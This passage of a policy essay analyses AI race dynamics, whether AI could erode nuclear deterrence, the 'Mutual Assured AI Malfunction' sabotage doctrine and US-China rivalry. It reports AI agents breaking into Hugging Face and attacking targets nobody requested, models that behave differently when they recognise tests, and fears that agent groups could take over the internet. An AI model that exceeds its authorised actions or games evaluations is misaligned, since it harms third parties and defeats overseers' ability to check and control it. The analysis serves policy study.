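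Kreps's argument therefore depends heavily on her time horizon, which now looks long. Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, warned that AI-driven research could bring a rapid series of advances in the basic training of models as soon as 2027. His warning makes it harder to assume a wait until 2040, though it is not a forecast of AGI. Kreps's dates are closer to older estimates. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite a 2022 survey in which experts gave, on average, a 50 percent chance that AI would surpass people at all job tasks by 2060.

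Telling companies or armies to hurry is likely to make development secret as well as fast. Kreps concedes that openness creates a prisoner's dilemma, because a state that reveals its progress may lose to one that does not. Faster development also makes information go out of date sooner. If a government's intelligence is six months old, its rival's actual capability is 1.4 times the estimate if capability doubles every year, and twice the estimate if it doubles every six months. The yearly chance of miscalculation might therefore rise with speed, and the table does not account for this.

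Slow, visible development would keep most of the benefit Kreps wants and give inspectors time to work out what to look for. She fears that a slow path would produce many unregulated, opaque systems just short of AGI, but this objection applies more to secrecy than to slowness. Satellite photographs, rather than faster missile production, corrected American estimates of the missile gap. The drawback of slow development is that any help AGI could give in a crisis would arrive later.

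### Does knowing a rival's position calm a race?

The table also assumes that openness always helps, but learning that a rival is close behind can make a state more reckless. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager built their model of technology races to study this. It has two states and keeps most of Armstrong and colleagues' set-up. Each state's performance, k, is its capability minus its safety level.

In the earlier model, the highest performance always wins. In the newer one, luck also matters:

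chance that state 1 wins = e^(mk₁) / (e^(mk₁) + e^(mk₂))

The number m measures how decisive a small lead is. If one state's performance is 0.1 higher than the other's, its chance of winning is 52 percent when m is 1, 65 percent when m is 6 and 88 percent when m is 20. A higher m usually makes the race more dangerous, because a small cut in safety then raises a state's chance of winning by more.

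Emery-Xu and colleagues find, like Armstrong and colleagues, that it is at least as safe for states to know nobody's capability as for each to know only its own. If each state already knows its own, whether it is safer for them to learn each other's too depends on m. In the main example, with bitter rivals, learning each other's capability reduces the danger when m is below about 6 and increases it when m is higher.

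When states keep their progress secret, the risk comes mostly from a weak state gambling that its rival is weak too. Openness can prevent this gamble by showing that the rival is far ahead. But openness also tempts close rivals to gamble, and when small leads matter a great deal, that harm outweighs the benefit.

Emery-Xu and colleagues give historical examples of both effects. They suggest that an honest Soviet disclosure might have prevented the American race to close the missile gap. The launch of Sputnik, by contrast, revealed a close race in space. Eisenhower had given little priority to the speed of the American satellite programme, but he changed course after Sputnik, and the first American satellite followed within four months. South Africa kept its nuclear weapons secret through the 1980s and did not set off a race with its rivals. The researchers chose these cases to fit their model,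 so the cases illustrate it but do not test it. The American missile build-up also continued after satellites had revealed the truth about the gap, which weakens the missile example.

The history of the atomic bomb suggests that races become more decisive as they near their end. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists still published important results. By 1942, secrecy had replaced publication, and the Americans knew enough to forecast when their bombs would be ready. They then spent heavily. If AI follows the same course, visible progress will calm rivals while AGI is distant but provoke them as it gets close, which is when Kreps most wants rivals to be able to see that progress.

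In the basic version of the model, only the winner can cause a disaster. But the Hugging Face break-in involved an AI model that OpenAI had not released, so any developer might cause a disaster while testing. If the risk depends equally on both states' precautions, and enmity is 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1, two states that know neither their own capability nor their rival's choose only 55 percent as much safety as in the basic version. This is because each state bears the full burden of its own caution, while its rival gets part of the benefit.

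Openness about safeguards could have a different effect from openness about capability. OpenAI's policy lets it relax its requirements when a rival is careless, so proof that a rival was careful would remove that justification. InfoCom reports that OpenAI says it does not know whether other laboratories apply comparable standards.

### Can anyone see how far a rival has got?

Computing power is the easiest thing to observe. Brundage notes that few companies make the most advanced chips, and that large data centres are hard to hide and use a lot of electricity, so outsiders can estimate roughly how much computing power a country has. It is much harder to find out what that computing power is being used for or who controls it, since a company can rent a data centre abroad. Better algorithms also let a developer achieve more with the same chips, and satellite images can't show algorithms.

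Published tests mostly cover released models, and a company's best models may be secret. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets its legal duties, applies its risk assessments to internal models only in some cases. The public learned what one unreleased model could do because the model broke into another company. A government's own military project might reveal even less.

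In November 2026 OpenAI went beyond the moderate transparency that Kreps assumes. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) contains the company's internal record of perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text, which had not previously been made public. Pachocki accepted that publishing it would show competitors more clearly where OpenAI stands, but thought shared safety measures were more urgent. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*, no comparable figures are available from other laboratories, which usually treat them as trade secrets.

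Outsiders cannot check OpenAI's figures either, because they come from tests on its private code. Comparing companies would also be difficult because Anthropic's models divide text into more pieces, called tokens, than OpenAI's do, as Davidmanheim (2026) points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*. Suppose two models predict a document equally well, with a total error of 700. If one divides it into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,250, their errors per token are 0.70 and 0.56, so the second wrongly appears more advanced. The measure also misses improvements from later training, such as learning to reason step by step.

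Independent inspectors could solve part of this problem. ITPro reports that OpenAI has agreed to give four organisations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, access to some of its internal models, code and training data. These organisations could report publicly on whether OpenAI's safeguards work without revealing how its models are built. But a hostile government might not trust the findings, since OpenAI made the agreements itself.

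Even full access might not be enough if models behave differently when they recognise a test. Pachocki expects them to get better at this and the main current methods of checking their behaviour to become less reliable, according to Free Press Journal. Kreps relies partly on test results as signs of progress, so this source of reassurance may weaken as AGI approaches. Pachocki also expects important new abilities when OpenAI's score falls to about 0.7, but he does not know what they will be and says the company may not be testing for them. A rival could therefore know OpenAI's exact score and still misjudge what its models can do.

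## Could a lead in AI defeat nuclear deterrence, and would rivals attack to prevent it?

Whether a rival's AI models will soon let it disarm a nuclear power matters more than most other questions about them. Today even a superpower cannot overthrow North Korea's government without risking nuclear retaliation. A state whose AI removed that risk would have a decisive strategic advantage. A government that expects AI to provide this advantage may rush to get it first, or attack a state that is about to get it.

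The volume by Kreps and colleagues includes a sceptical chapter by James Fearon. He objects that people often assume AGI could do anything they can imagine, which makes sensible policy discussion impossible. He adds that if its powers had no limits, racing to build it would make little sense, because nobody could safely trust even their own government with it. Fearon prefers to ask what a superintelligence could not do. It would still have to obey the laws of physics, and it could not know where a general would attack if the general decided by tossing a coin in private, at least until the general gave the order.

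### Finding submarines and mobile missiles

Strategists use the term "splendid first strike" for an attack that destroys all of an enemy's nuclear weapons at once. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told 80,000 Hours that AI might make one easier. To find submarines, AI could combine sonar with magnetic sensors that detect a steel hull and satellite radar that picks up a faint wake on the surface. Underwater drones could then follow the submarine. On land, AI could search satellite images for missile trucks much faster than human analysts can, which would shrink the area an attacker had to bomb.

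Winter-Levy and Lalwani doubt that this would be enough. Seawater blocks radar, and modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide because neither has detected the other. Watching even part of the ocean would take an enormous number of drones, most of which cannot stay out for long. The hiding side also has cheap countermeasures that don't require good AI. It can play recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers, hang netting over roads, build dummy missile trucks and make the real ones drive faster.

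Suppose a state has ten missile submarines at sea, and an attacker has a 95 percent chance of finding and sinking each one. If the attempts are independent, the chance of sinking all ten is only 60 percent. To be 99 percent sure of sinking them all, the attacker would need a 99.9 percent chance against each. Winter-Levy says one submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads, so a single survivor could devastate the attacker's cities. If every attempt relied on the same AI system, the attempts would not be independent, and the chance of sinking all ten could be closer to 95 percent. But if the system was wrong, most of the submarines might survive.

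Fearon stresses that the attacker could not rehearse the attack. Success would depend on thousands of sensors, missiles and people all working as planned on the first attempt, and he cannot see how even AGI could estimate the odds. A state that feared for its submarines could also hide weapons on the seabed, in remote orbits or inside the attacker's own country. Russia has already developed Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo with a very long range, apparently in part because it was worried about American missile defences.

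### Disabling command systems

An attacker might instead try to stop the order to retaliate from reaching the weapons. Some command bunkers are 700 metres underground, where even a direct nuclear hit would probably not destroy them. Killing the leaders may not prevent retaliation either. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister with instructions for the commander if a nuclear attack has destroyed the country. The Soviet Union built a system, Dead Hand, meant to trigger retaliation automatically if the leadership was gone.

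Winter-Levy considers cyberattack the most plausible way for AI to threaten command systems. Even a short disruption might give an attacker time to hunt for submarines and missile trucks. But the attacker could not test its software on the real network, because a test might look like the start of a nuclear war. Fearon recommends isolating command systems more strictly from outside networks and using printed tables of random codes.

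These arguments date from 2025, and AI has since become much better at breaking into computer networks, as OpenAI's "Critical" rating of a new model indicates. This makes the cyber route more worrying, although nuclear command networks are among the best protected and states can use AI to find flaws in their own networks. The danger is greatest if only one side has such a model. An attacker would still have to destroy the other side's weapons before that side repaired the damage to its networks.

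### Missile defence and the price of weapons

The attacker might also try to shoot down whatever survived. A land-based missile travels between the United States and Russia or China in less than half an hour, at about 20 times the speed of sound. The defence has to track each missile and distinguish real warheads from decoys, which are usually cheaper than the interceptors. According to Winter-Levy, the United States has discussed spending about $3.5 trillion over 20 years on a system that might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's. Fearon adds that a state can deliver a nuclear bomb without a missile. Smugglers might bring in a small nuclear device, just as they bring in huge quantities of drugs despite great efforts to stop them.

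*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) makes the strongest opposing case. It argues that the main obstacle to a disarming strike has been its cost, and that AI could cut the cost of designing and building military hardware about tenfold by the mid-2030s. The leading country could then afford satellites that sweep the oceans with radar and lasers, underwater drones to follow what they find, and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit. It could also use small, very accurate nuclear warheads. Pimpale estimates that a strike with these might kill tens of thousands of people instead of millions, which would weaken moral objections to launching it.

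The argument depends on what each side must spend to offset the other. In Pimpale's example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor needed to stop it costs $10 million, so the defence is unaffordable. Pimpale forecasts that AI will cut the interceptor's price tenfold, which would only make it as expensive as the missile, and a few good decoys would then restore the missile's advantage. A hundredfold cut, to $100,000, would make the interceptor cheaper than the missile.

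Even a tenfold fall in costs would be hard to achieve. Pimpale cites the accounts of two rocket launch companies, in which research and administration make up about half of one company's spending and 70 percent of the other's. If AI made all of that work free, total costs would fall by a factor of two or three. The rest of the fall would have to come from production, where Pimpale also expects large savings. For example, an instrument that measures which way a satellite is pointing can cost more than $100,000, although its parts may cost only a few thousand. Such savings are plausible for specialised parts that companies make in small numbers, but less so for fuel, metal and launches.

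However, the leader might not need a cost advantage if AI made it much richer than its rival. Pimpale's argument is therefore a good reason not to assume that deterrence will last for decades without effort to maintain it. It is weaker as a forecast that deterrence will fail in the mid-2030s, because the rival could watch the satellites and interceptors going up for years.

### Would partial success be enough?

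AI might allow a strike that destroyed 90 percent of an enemy's weapons. Winter-Levy reports that specialists disagree about how much this would matter. Most academics think it would change little, because the remaining 10 percent would still be devastating. American policy, however, has long aimed to limit the damage from a nuclear war, on the view that losing two cities is very different from losing 20. The disagreement is about politics and values, so better technology cannot settle it.

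Fearon thinks a leader who believed the odds had improved would probably still not attack out of the blue, because few political aims are worth the risk. He is more worried about an intense crisis in which each side fears the other will strike first. The steps states take to protect their forces also create dangers. Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, reports that the United States, China and Russia are all upgrading their arsenals to close gaps they perceive in their deterrents. AI is at most one reason for these upgrades.

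If second-strike forces survive, an AI lead is worth much less than its supporters expect. Fearon compares conflict without nuclear weapons to wrestling, where size and strength usually win. He compares conflict between nuclear powers to an auction, where each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, so a weak state that cares more can outbid a strong one. Winter-Levy says the United States and South Korea together have about 1,000 times North Korea's economic output and still cannot make it do what they want on matters it cares about. He accepts that AI may create other kinds of pressure that bypass nuclear weapons, but economic sanctions and cyberattacks have a poor record of coercing nuclear powers.

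### Windows of vulnerability

Most of these reassurances assume that a threatened state has time to respond. Winter-Levy says the crucial question is whether AI progress turns into a military advantage faster than rivals adapt. If the leader learned to track submarines within one year and its rival needed three years to hide them again, the rival would be exposed for two years. This happened to a lesser degree from the 1960s to the 1980s, when the US Navy was sometimes good at following Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open Atlantic. It was never good enough for a disarming strike.

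A very fast advance would make such windows more likely. Some people expect a fast takeoff, in which AI goes from below human ability to far above it within weeks or months. A window could open without rivals knowing, because they would notice a fleet of new satellites but might not notice better software for analysing data the leader already collected.

Armed forces usually change more slowly than technology. They would have to test the new system, rewrite their plans and persuade a president. Lalwani asks whether a president, told that AI had located every Chinese nuclear weapon with complete certainty, would believe it and risk everything on it. The United States had a nuclear monopoly for four years after 1945 and did not use it to attack the Soviet Union.

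These are good reasons to think that the leader would not use a brief window, but they may not reassure its rival, which has to judge what the leader might do. The rival could give junior commanders the authority to launch, or it could cut communications that an enemy might intercept. Both would make the rival harder to disarm and an accidental launch more likely. A window could therefore cause a disaster even if the leader never meant to use it, or if the rival wrongly believed there was one.

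### When a state might attack to stop a rival

A state that expects its rival to become much stronger may prefer to fight before that happens. In the simplest version of this logic, it attacks when it expects to lose more by waiting than by going to war now. Suppose a government would lose 100 points if a rival came to dominate it, and 20 points if it went to war now. If war would end the threat for good, the government should attack once it thinks the rival has more than a 20 percent chance of dominating it.

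Attacks on an AI project would probably delay the rival without ending the threat. Suppose missile strikes on data centres halve the rival's chance of dominance but carry a loss of 20 points, including the risk of a wider war. Suppose also that covert sabotage reduces that chance by a sixth and carries a loss of 2 points. The table shows the total expected loss from each choice.

| Government's estimate of the rival's chance of dominance | Wait | Covert sabotage | Missile strikes |
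|---|---|---|---|
| **10%** | 10 | 10.3 | 25 |
| **30%** | 30 | 27 | 35 |
| **60%** | 60 | 52 | 50 |

The government does best to wait at 10 percent, use sabotage at 30 percent and launch missiles at 60 percent. Sabotage does not achieve much, but it is attractive over a wide range because the government loses little by trying it.

Fearon's argument lowers the stakes, because a state whose rival leads in AI might lose only 30 points instead of 100 if nuclear deterrence holds. Missile strikes would then prevent at most 15 points of that loss but add 20, so they would not be worthwhile even if the rival seemed certain to win.

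But this helps only if leaders believe it. In another chapter of the same volume, the political scientist Karl Mueller argues that stability depends less on how fast AGI is coming, or what it will do, than on what leaders think about both. A mistaken intelligence report could move a government from the top row of the table to the bottom, even if its rival's AI hadn't changed. Even if a disarming strike is technically impossible, a leader who thinks a rival will soon be capable of one may attack. Mueller cites Japan, whose leaders began a disastrous war in 1941 because their prospects seemed desperate.

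He therefore advises a government that is ahead not to exaggerate the military power of AGI. This is difficult for Washington because AI companies have more influence over public expectations than it does, and dramatic promises help them attract investors. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, attribute an all-out race to the same belief, that the first state to reach AGI will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. This belief can therefore encourage the leader to hurry and its rival to attack.

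Mueller does not think an attack is inevitable. Wars between states are rare, and leaders usually avoid risks they know are large. China might also prefer to let American companies make the discoveries and then use them better, which would give it more reason to spy on their laboratories than to destroy them. Its leaders may doubt that Washington could control an AGI built by a private company.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

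In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose using rivals' temptation to attack as a deterrent. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They call their idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction (MAD), in which two nuclear powers can each destroy the other even after suffering a first strike. Under MAIM, a state that aggressively seeks to dominate others through AI can expect them to sabotage its project before it succeeds.

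As in *The Manhattan Trap*, rivals have reason to stop a superintelligence project whether its builder would keep or lose control of it. Hendrycks and colleagues worry most about an "intelligence recursion," in which AI does all the research needed to build better AI and a small lead could quickly become a huge one.

In the sabotage Hendrycks and colleagues describe, a rival could begin by spying and secretly tampering with a model's training, then move on to cyberattacks on a data centre's power or cooling, and eventually to missile strikes. To keep the conflict under control, they want states to make clear in advance how they would escalate, to build data centres away from cities, and to find ways of telling dangerous projects from ordinary consumer services.

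Proponents of mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) believe that it already describes the situation and that governments only need to make it more stable. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, explain why sabotage would be feasible. The largest data centres are too big and hot to put underground easily, security at most AI laboratories is poor, and powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. Intelligence agencies and military cyber units also already spy on rivals and prepare cyberattacks.

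This shows that states could interfere with a rival's AI, but not that they are ready to risk war over it. Hendrycks and colleagues cite earlier interest in preventive action, including the American debate in the 1960s about attacking China's nuclear programme, but that attack never took place. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, observes that neither Washington nor Beijing seems to expect a sudden, decisive defeat in AI. If so, governments still have little of the fear that would lead them to sabotage a rival's AI.

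### Is the threat credible?

Iskander Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr criticised MAIM in an earlier essay for RAND. According to Mazarr, they argued that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. A threat to do so is therefore hard to believe.

Hendrycks and Khoja would answer that a saboteur does not need to hit hundreds of sites, because it could corrupt a model during training, steal or damage its code, or cut off the supply of chips. This is a reasonable reply if the aim is delay. Unlike Iran's missile launchers in 2026, a data centre also cannot be moved and hidden. But once a model is trained, its owner can store copies elsewhere, so destroying the data centre would not destroy the model.

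The United States and China also both have nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM with American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme, but Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with when it was attacked in 2025 and 2026. Missile strikes on Chinese or American data centres would be much riskier. The most believable threats are therefore of small, deniable sabotage, which is also the least likely to stop a determined project.

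Chinese and American laboratories may also be too close for such deterrence to be necessary. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, argue that AI deterrence is unlike nuclear deterrence. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, the pair also question whether either country could gain a decisive advantage when the two are probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that an intelligence recursion could turn those months into an insurmountable lead. Much of the case for MAIM depends on that possibility. If AI improves gradually and unevenly, as Mazarr expects, neither side may ever have to choose between attacking and submitting.

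### What would trigger an attack?

A threat works best if the other side knows what will trigger it. Critics say that AI progress has no obvious threshold, unlike the launch of a missile. Hendrycks and Khoja propose setting the threshold at a large number of AI systems designing the next generation without human involvement. They also argue that a threshold need not be exact. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response. The generals have never said exactly how destructive, yet no rival has taken down the American power grid.

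The comparison is only partly convincing. Everyone would notice if the power grid failed, but a company can hand its research over to AI a little at a time. If people at a laboratory approved the main decisions and AI did everything else, two governments could honestly disagree about whether it had crossed the line. There may also be other reasons nobody has attacked the grid, such as having nothing to gain.

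Timing is a further difficulty. MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, by David Abecassis, says such a regime needs a stage of AI progress that rivals can detect and interrupt in time. Abecassis fears a recursion could be over within days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put it at months to years, and that inspections would allow states to agree on an earlier threshold. An earlier threshold would leave more time but also forbid more useful work, giving companies and governments more reason to resist it.

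### Could rivals see it coming?

Jason Ross Arnold explains in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that a state might see China buying large numbers of advanced chips for an ordinary cloud computing service and wrongly assume that it was building superintelligence. The state might also miss a better algorithm that needed few chips. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials with a powerful model that had cost much less than comparable American ones. Arnold adds that governments would hide or understate their progress to avoid sabotage.

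False alarms could outnumber real ones even if intelligence was good. Suppose a rival has a 5 percent chance of being close to dominance in a given year. An intelligence service would detect this 90 percent of the time, and would raise a false alarm in 10 percent of the years when the rival was not close. About 68 percent of its alarms would then be false.

| | Chance in a given year |
|---|---|
| **Real threat and an alarm** | 4.5% |
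| **Real threat but no alarm** | 0.5% |
| **No threat but an alarm** | 9.5% |
| **No threat and no alarm** | 85.5% |

An alarm would come in 14 percent of years, and about two-thirds of alarms would be false. A government that attacked after every alarm would usually attack a rival that was not close to dominance. If it waited for confirmation, it might act too late when the threat was real.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that this uncertainty comes from the race and would exist even if no one had proposed MAIM. They also say MAIM would reduce it by encouraging inspections. The first claim is true, but uncertainty is more dangerous when states have promised to attack because of it. Inspections would help, but they don't require MAIM, and a government might not want to show inspectors which targets to hit.

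### Retaliating afterwards or attacking beforehand

Mazarr's deepest objection is that MAIM reverses the logic of MAD. Nuclear deterrence lasted because neither side could gain by striking first and both could retaliate afterwards, whereas MAIM depends on being able to strike first. Having to stop a rival's project in time takes away the option to wait and see, which a state has when it can retaliate after an attack. The RAND critics feared "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

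Hendrycks and Khoja agree that MAIM differs from MAD, but they write that it is a mistake to judge MAIM by MAD's standards because it does not rely on retaliation. They argue that the prospect of losing a project is enough to discourage a state from pursuing it, whether or not the state could identify the saboteur. They also want MAIM to last only for some years, until states can move to a more stable, verifiable arrangement.

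The reply correctly separates the two forms of deterrence, but it concedes Mazarr's worry that MAIM works only if striking first brings an advantage, which is the opposite of crisis stability. Hendrycks and Khoja call the sabotage pre-emptive, but it would usually be preventive, and secure nuclear forces do less to discourage preventive attacks.

Mueller notes that nobody could secretly bomb an American data centre, but a state might expect to get away with something subtler, and such attacks are therefore hard to deter. A state that could not tell who or what had damaged its project might also blame the wrong country, or mistake an ordinary technical failure for sabotage.

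### Does the threat slow a project down or drive it into hiding?

Rehman and his co-authors argue that MAIM might not deter a state determined to build superintelligence. The state would lose its project whether it stopped voluntarily or was sabotaged, so if sabotage is the only punishment, it loses little by trying. It may also succeed before anyone stops it, and its rivals might then no longer dare to attack.

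Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can help even without stopping a project completely. The state running the project would have to spend money and effort on protecting it, which would leave less for research. If the state kept going despite warnings and minor sabotage, its rivals would know that its intentions were hostile. Threatening to sabotage only the most dangerous methods might also lead the state to choose safer ones.

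To see how the threat changes a project's incentives, suppose rivals have a fixed chance each month of discovering a secret project and always stop it when they do. The table shows the project's chance of finishing undiscovered.

| | 10% chance of discovery each month | 5% chance of discovery each month |
|---|---|---|
| **Project takes 24 months** | 8% | 29% |
| **Project takes 12 months** | 28% | 54% |

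The state can more than triple its chance of success by working twice as fast or by halving the chance of discovery each month. Hendrycks and Khoja are right that secrecy has drawbacks, but it may still be worthwhile. If halving the monthly chance of discovery made the project take 36 months instead of 24, its chance of finishing would still double, from 8 to 16 percent. A faster project might be harder to hide, since it needs more computers and electricity, which are the easiest things for outsiders to see.

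To limit this problem, Hendrycks and colleagues advise against protecting AI projects in ways that a rival could see as a drastic escalation. Yet they also want to keep advanced AI away from terrorists, which requires better security at the same laboratories, and measures that prevent theft will often prevent sabotage too. Private companies own most of the American projects and have their own reasons to protect billions of dollars' worth of equipment.

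The state that is behind also has to hurry because, as Pimpale points out, sabotage works only if it comes before the leader has trained the systems that give it a decisive lead. Arnold describes how this could become a spiral, in which each side considers attacking because it expects the other to attack first.

A state also has little reason to slow down unless doing so will protect it from attack. Hendrycks and Khoja hope that the threat of attack will push governments towards inspections, since each would rather see into the other's project than face an uncontrolled race. Inspections could let a cautious state prove that it was holding back. Without them, a false alarm might lead a rival to sabotage that state anyway, and it would then wish that it had worked faster or hidden its project better.

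## How is rivalry with China used in the argument over the pace of AI?

Americans who worry about losing an AI race nearly always have China in mind as the rival. Since 2024, writers and officials have cited Chinese competition as a reason to build advanced AI faster. In September 2026, the head of a leading AI company asked the whole industry to slow down, but he argued that American companies should not slow so much that China catches up.

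### How China became a reason to hurry

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made an influential early argument in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that superintelligence would bring a decisive economic and military advantage, and that China was still a serious competitor. He urged the American government to copy the Manhattan Project and reach superintelligence first, according to *“不能让中国追上”，美国AI巨头越来越鹰* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Guancha (观察者网) that draws on reporting by the *Guardian*.

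Aschenbrenner also presented speed as a route to safety. He wrote that the United States could "cash in" part of a healthy lead to get safety right. With a two-year lead, a country can spend a year on safety research and still arrive first, which is impossible with a two-month lead. Washington could then use its strong position to negotiate international safety rules.

Rendall and colleagues find several gaps in this plan. China would have to refrain from attacking before the United States reached superintelligence, and then either accept American rules or lose a war whose damage Americans could bear. The leading government would also have to want to use its lead to improve safety, and they see little sign that the Trump administration does. The leading country may also not slow down, as the American missile build-up after 1961 showed.

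In November 2024, five months after Aschenbrenner's report, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. Guancha describes the commission as adopting the report's logic. The timing is consistent with Aschenbrenner having influenced the commission but does not prove it.

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, titled *Winning the Race*, had the broader aim of American dominance in AI as an industry, which it pursued mostly by removing obstacles for private companies. Rendall and colleagues quote the administration's promise to "dismantle unnecessary regulatory barriers". A country could sell the most AI in the world without building superintelligence, so evidence that China wants a large AI industry is not evidence that it wants superintelligence first. People on both sides of the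 argument often treat the two goals as the same.

AI companies made similar arguments. In the *Wall Street Journal*, Amodei and Pottinger (2025) told the incoming Trump administration that it had a chance to establish a historic advantage for the free world. Dario Amodei is chief executive of Anthropic, which makes Claude, and Matt Pottinger is a former deputy national security adviser. They expected AI to be smarter than Nobel Prize winners in most fields of science and engineering by 2027. An Anthropic co-founder, Clark (2025), told a House committee that AI built in authoritarian countries would inevitably carry authoritarianism with it, whatever its builders wanted. He also said that winning the race was necessary but not sufficient, because the technology itself was risky.

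### Amodei's call to slow down

On 12 September 2026, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* why the industry should now improve its models more slowly. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its own successors. The second was that the break-in at Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack, had shown what a group of badly behaved agents could do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a group might be able to take over the entire internet.

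Amodei thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because the models of that time were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently, and researchers would have learned little by studying them. He wrote that current models are a "gold mine" of insight into what goes wrong. If he is right, then in Binder's model of when to deploy superintelligence, each year of waiting now lowers the transition risk by more than it used to. Amodei believed that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger if researchers used it well.

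He proposed three steps:

- Each company gives outside evaluators lasting access like that of an employee, so that they can check its safety practices. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would need government support, because the law restricts how far competitors can coordinate.
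- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify that the other side is complying.

Other industry leaders quickly agreed. Elon Musk of xAI wrote that "Dario is right", and Sam Altman of OpenAI also backed the idea of pacing the frontier, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Says US Already Has The Power To Rein In AI Firms*. Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind agreed too, and that OpenAI promised to admit independent evaluators as well.

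This agreement surprised many people because the companies are fierce competitors. Martin, in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, attributes it partly to events in the preceding weeks. These included the Hugging Face break-in and a warning from Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade, which Anthropic's head of alignment science echoed. Anthropic had also reported that users in several countries had tried to use Claude for research that could help make biological weapons.

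Martin compares the companies' position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which neither Anthropic nor OpenAI wants to slow down without some assurance that the other will not take advantage. If that is right, a company that publicly supports a joint slowdown commits itself to little, because it has to act only if the others do, though it commits itself to more if it also offers to admit inspectors.

### Why Trump and Beijing both objected

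President Trump rejected the idea two days later. In a post quoted by Asianet Newsable, he wrote that there was "a SICK conspiracy going on against AI and Data Centers" and that only China was happy about it. He said that his government already had enough power over the companies and that the United States was leading. He summed up his view as "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" He was describing AI as a contest with a finishing line and a single prize, as in winner-takes-all models of AI races. There may be no finishing line if the benefits of AI go to whoever uses it well.

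Some commentators took Trump's side. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, thought his instincts were correct and that Beijing would benefit. Nikesh Arora, who runs the security company Palo Alto Networks, questioned the motives behind the proposal, according to Asianet Newsable.

Beijing objected to what Amodei wrote about China, though it might have been expected to welcome an American slowdown. He had warned that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger for the United States and the world" and asked Washington to keep its restrictions on advanced chips. KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) quotes a foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, who said that fearmongering and vicious competition would only disrupt the governance of AI. The state-run newspaper *Global Times* called the essay a "Cold War playbook".

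China's leaders are also alarmed by foreign AI. The day after Amodei's essay appeared, Chen Yixin, a senior security official, accused "certain nations" of using their advantage in AI to hold back other countries. The Korea Times' *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China* (2026) also reports his warning that AI in the hands of hostile forces could threaten China's political system and critical infrastructure. Amodei and Chen each described the other country's AI as a danger and their own as protection, much as the security dilemma predicts.

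### A slowdown that depends on staying ahead

NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* points out that Amodei and Trump, despite their quarrel, both wanted to stop China from catching up. Amodei wanted democracies to keep a lead "as large as possible". He asked for an end to sales of advanced chips to China, a crackdown on smuggling, and measures against unauthorised distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a better one. A few days earlier, three American security agencies had accused Chinese developers of doing this on a large scale. China's commerce ministry called the accusation groundless and said many AI companies use distillation.

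Kumari (2026), in *AI slow down*, notes that Amodei himself accepts that the American lead limits how far democratic countries can slow down on their own. Suppose, for example, that the United States would reach some critical level of AI in 12 months at full speed, and China in 20. The table gives the longest delay the United States could accept and still reach that level no later than China.

| Assumption about China | Longest American delay |
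|---|---|
| It advances at its usual speed, whatever the United States does | 8 months |
| Half of its progress comes from following American models | 16 months |
| Restrictions on chips and distillation halve its speed | 28 months |

In the first row, the delay cannot exceed the lead, so an eight-month lead is too short for the year or two that Amodei wants. In the second row, a slower United States also gives China less to copy. If a share f of Chinese progress depends on American progress, the longest delay is the lead divided by 1 − f. In the third row, the restrictions allow a much longer delay than the lead alone, which explains why Amodei puts a slowdown and export controls in the same plan. Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* quotes his belief that the measures could widen the American lead significantly over the next three to five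 years.

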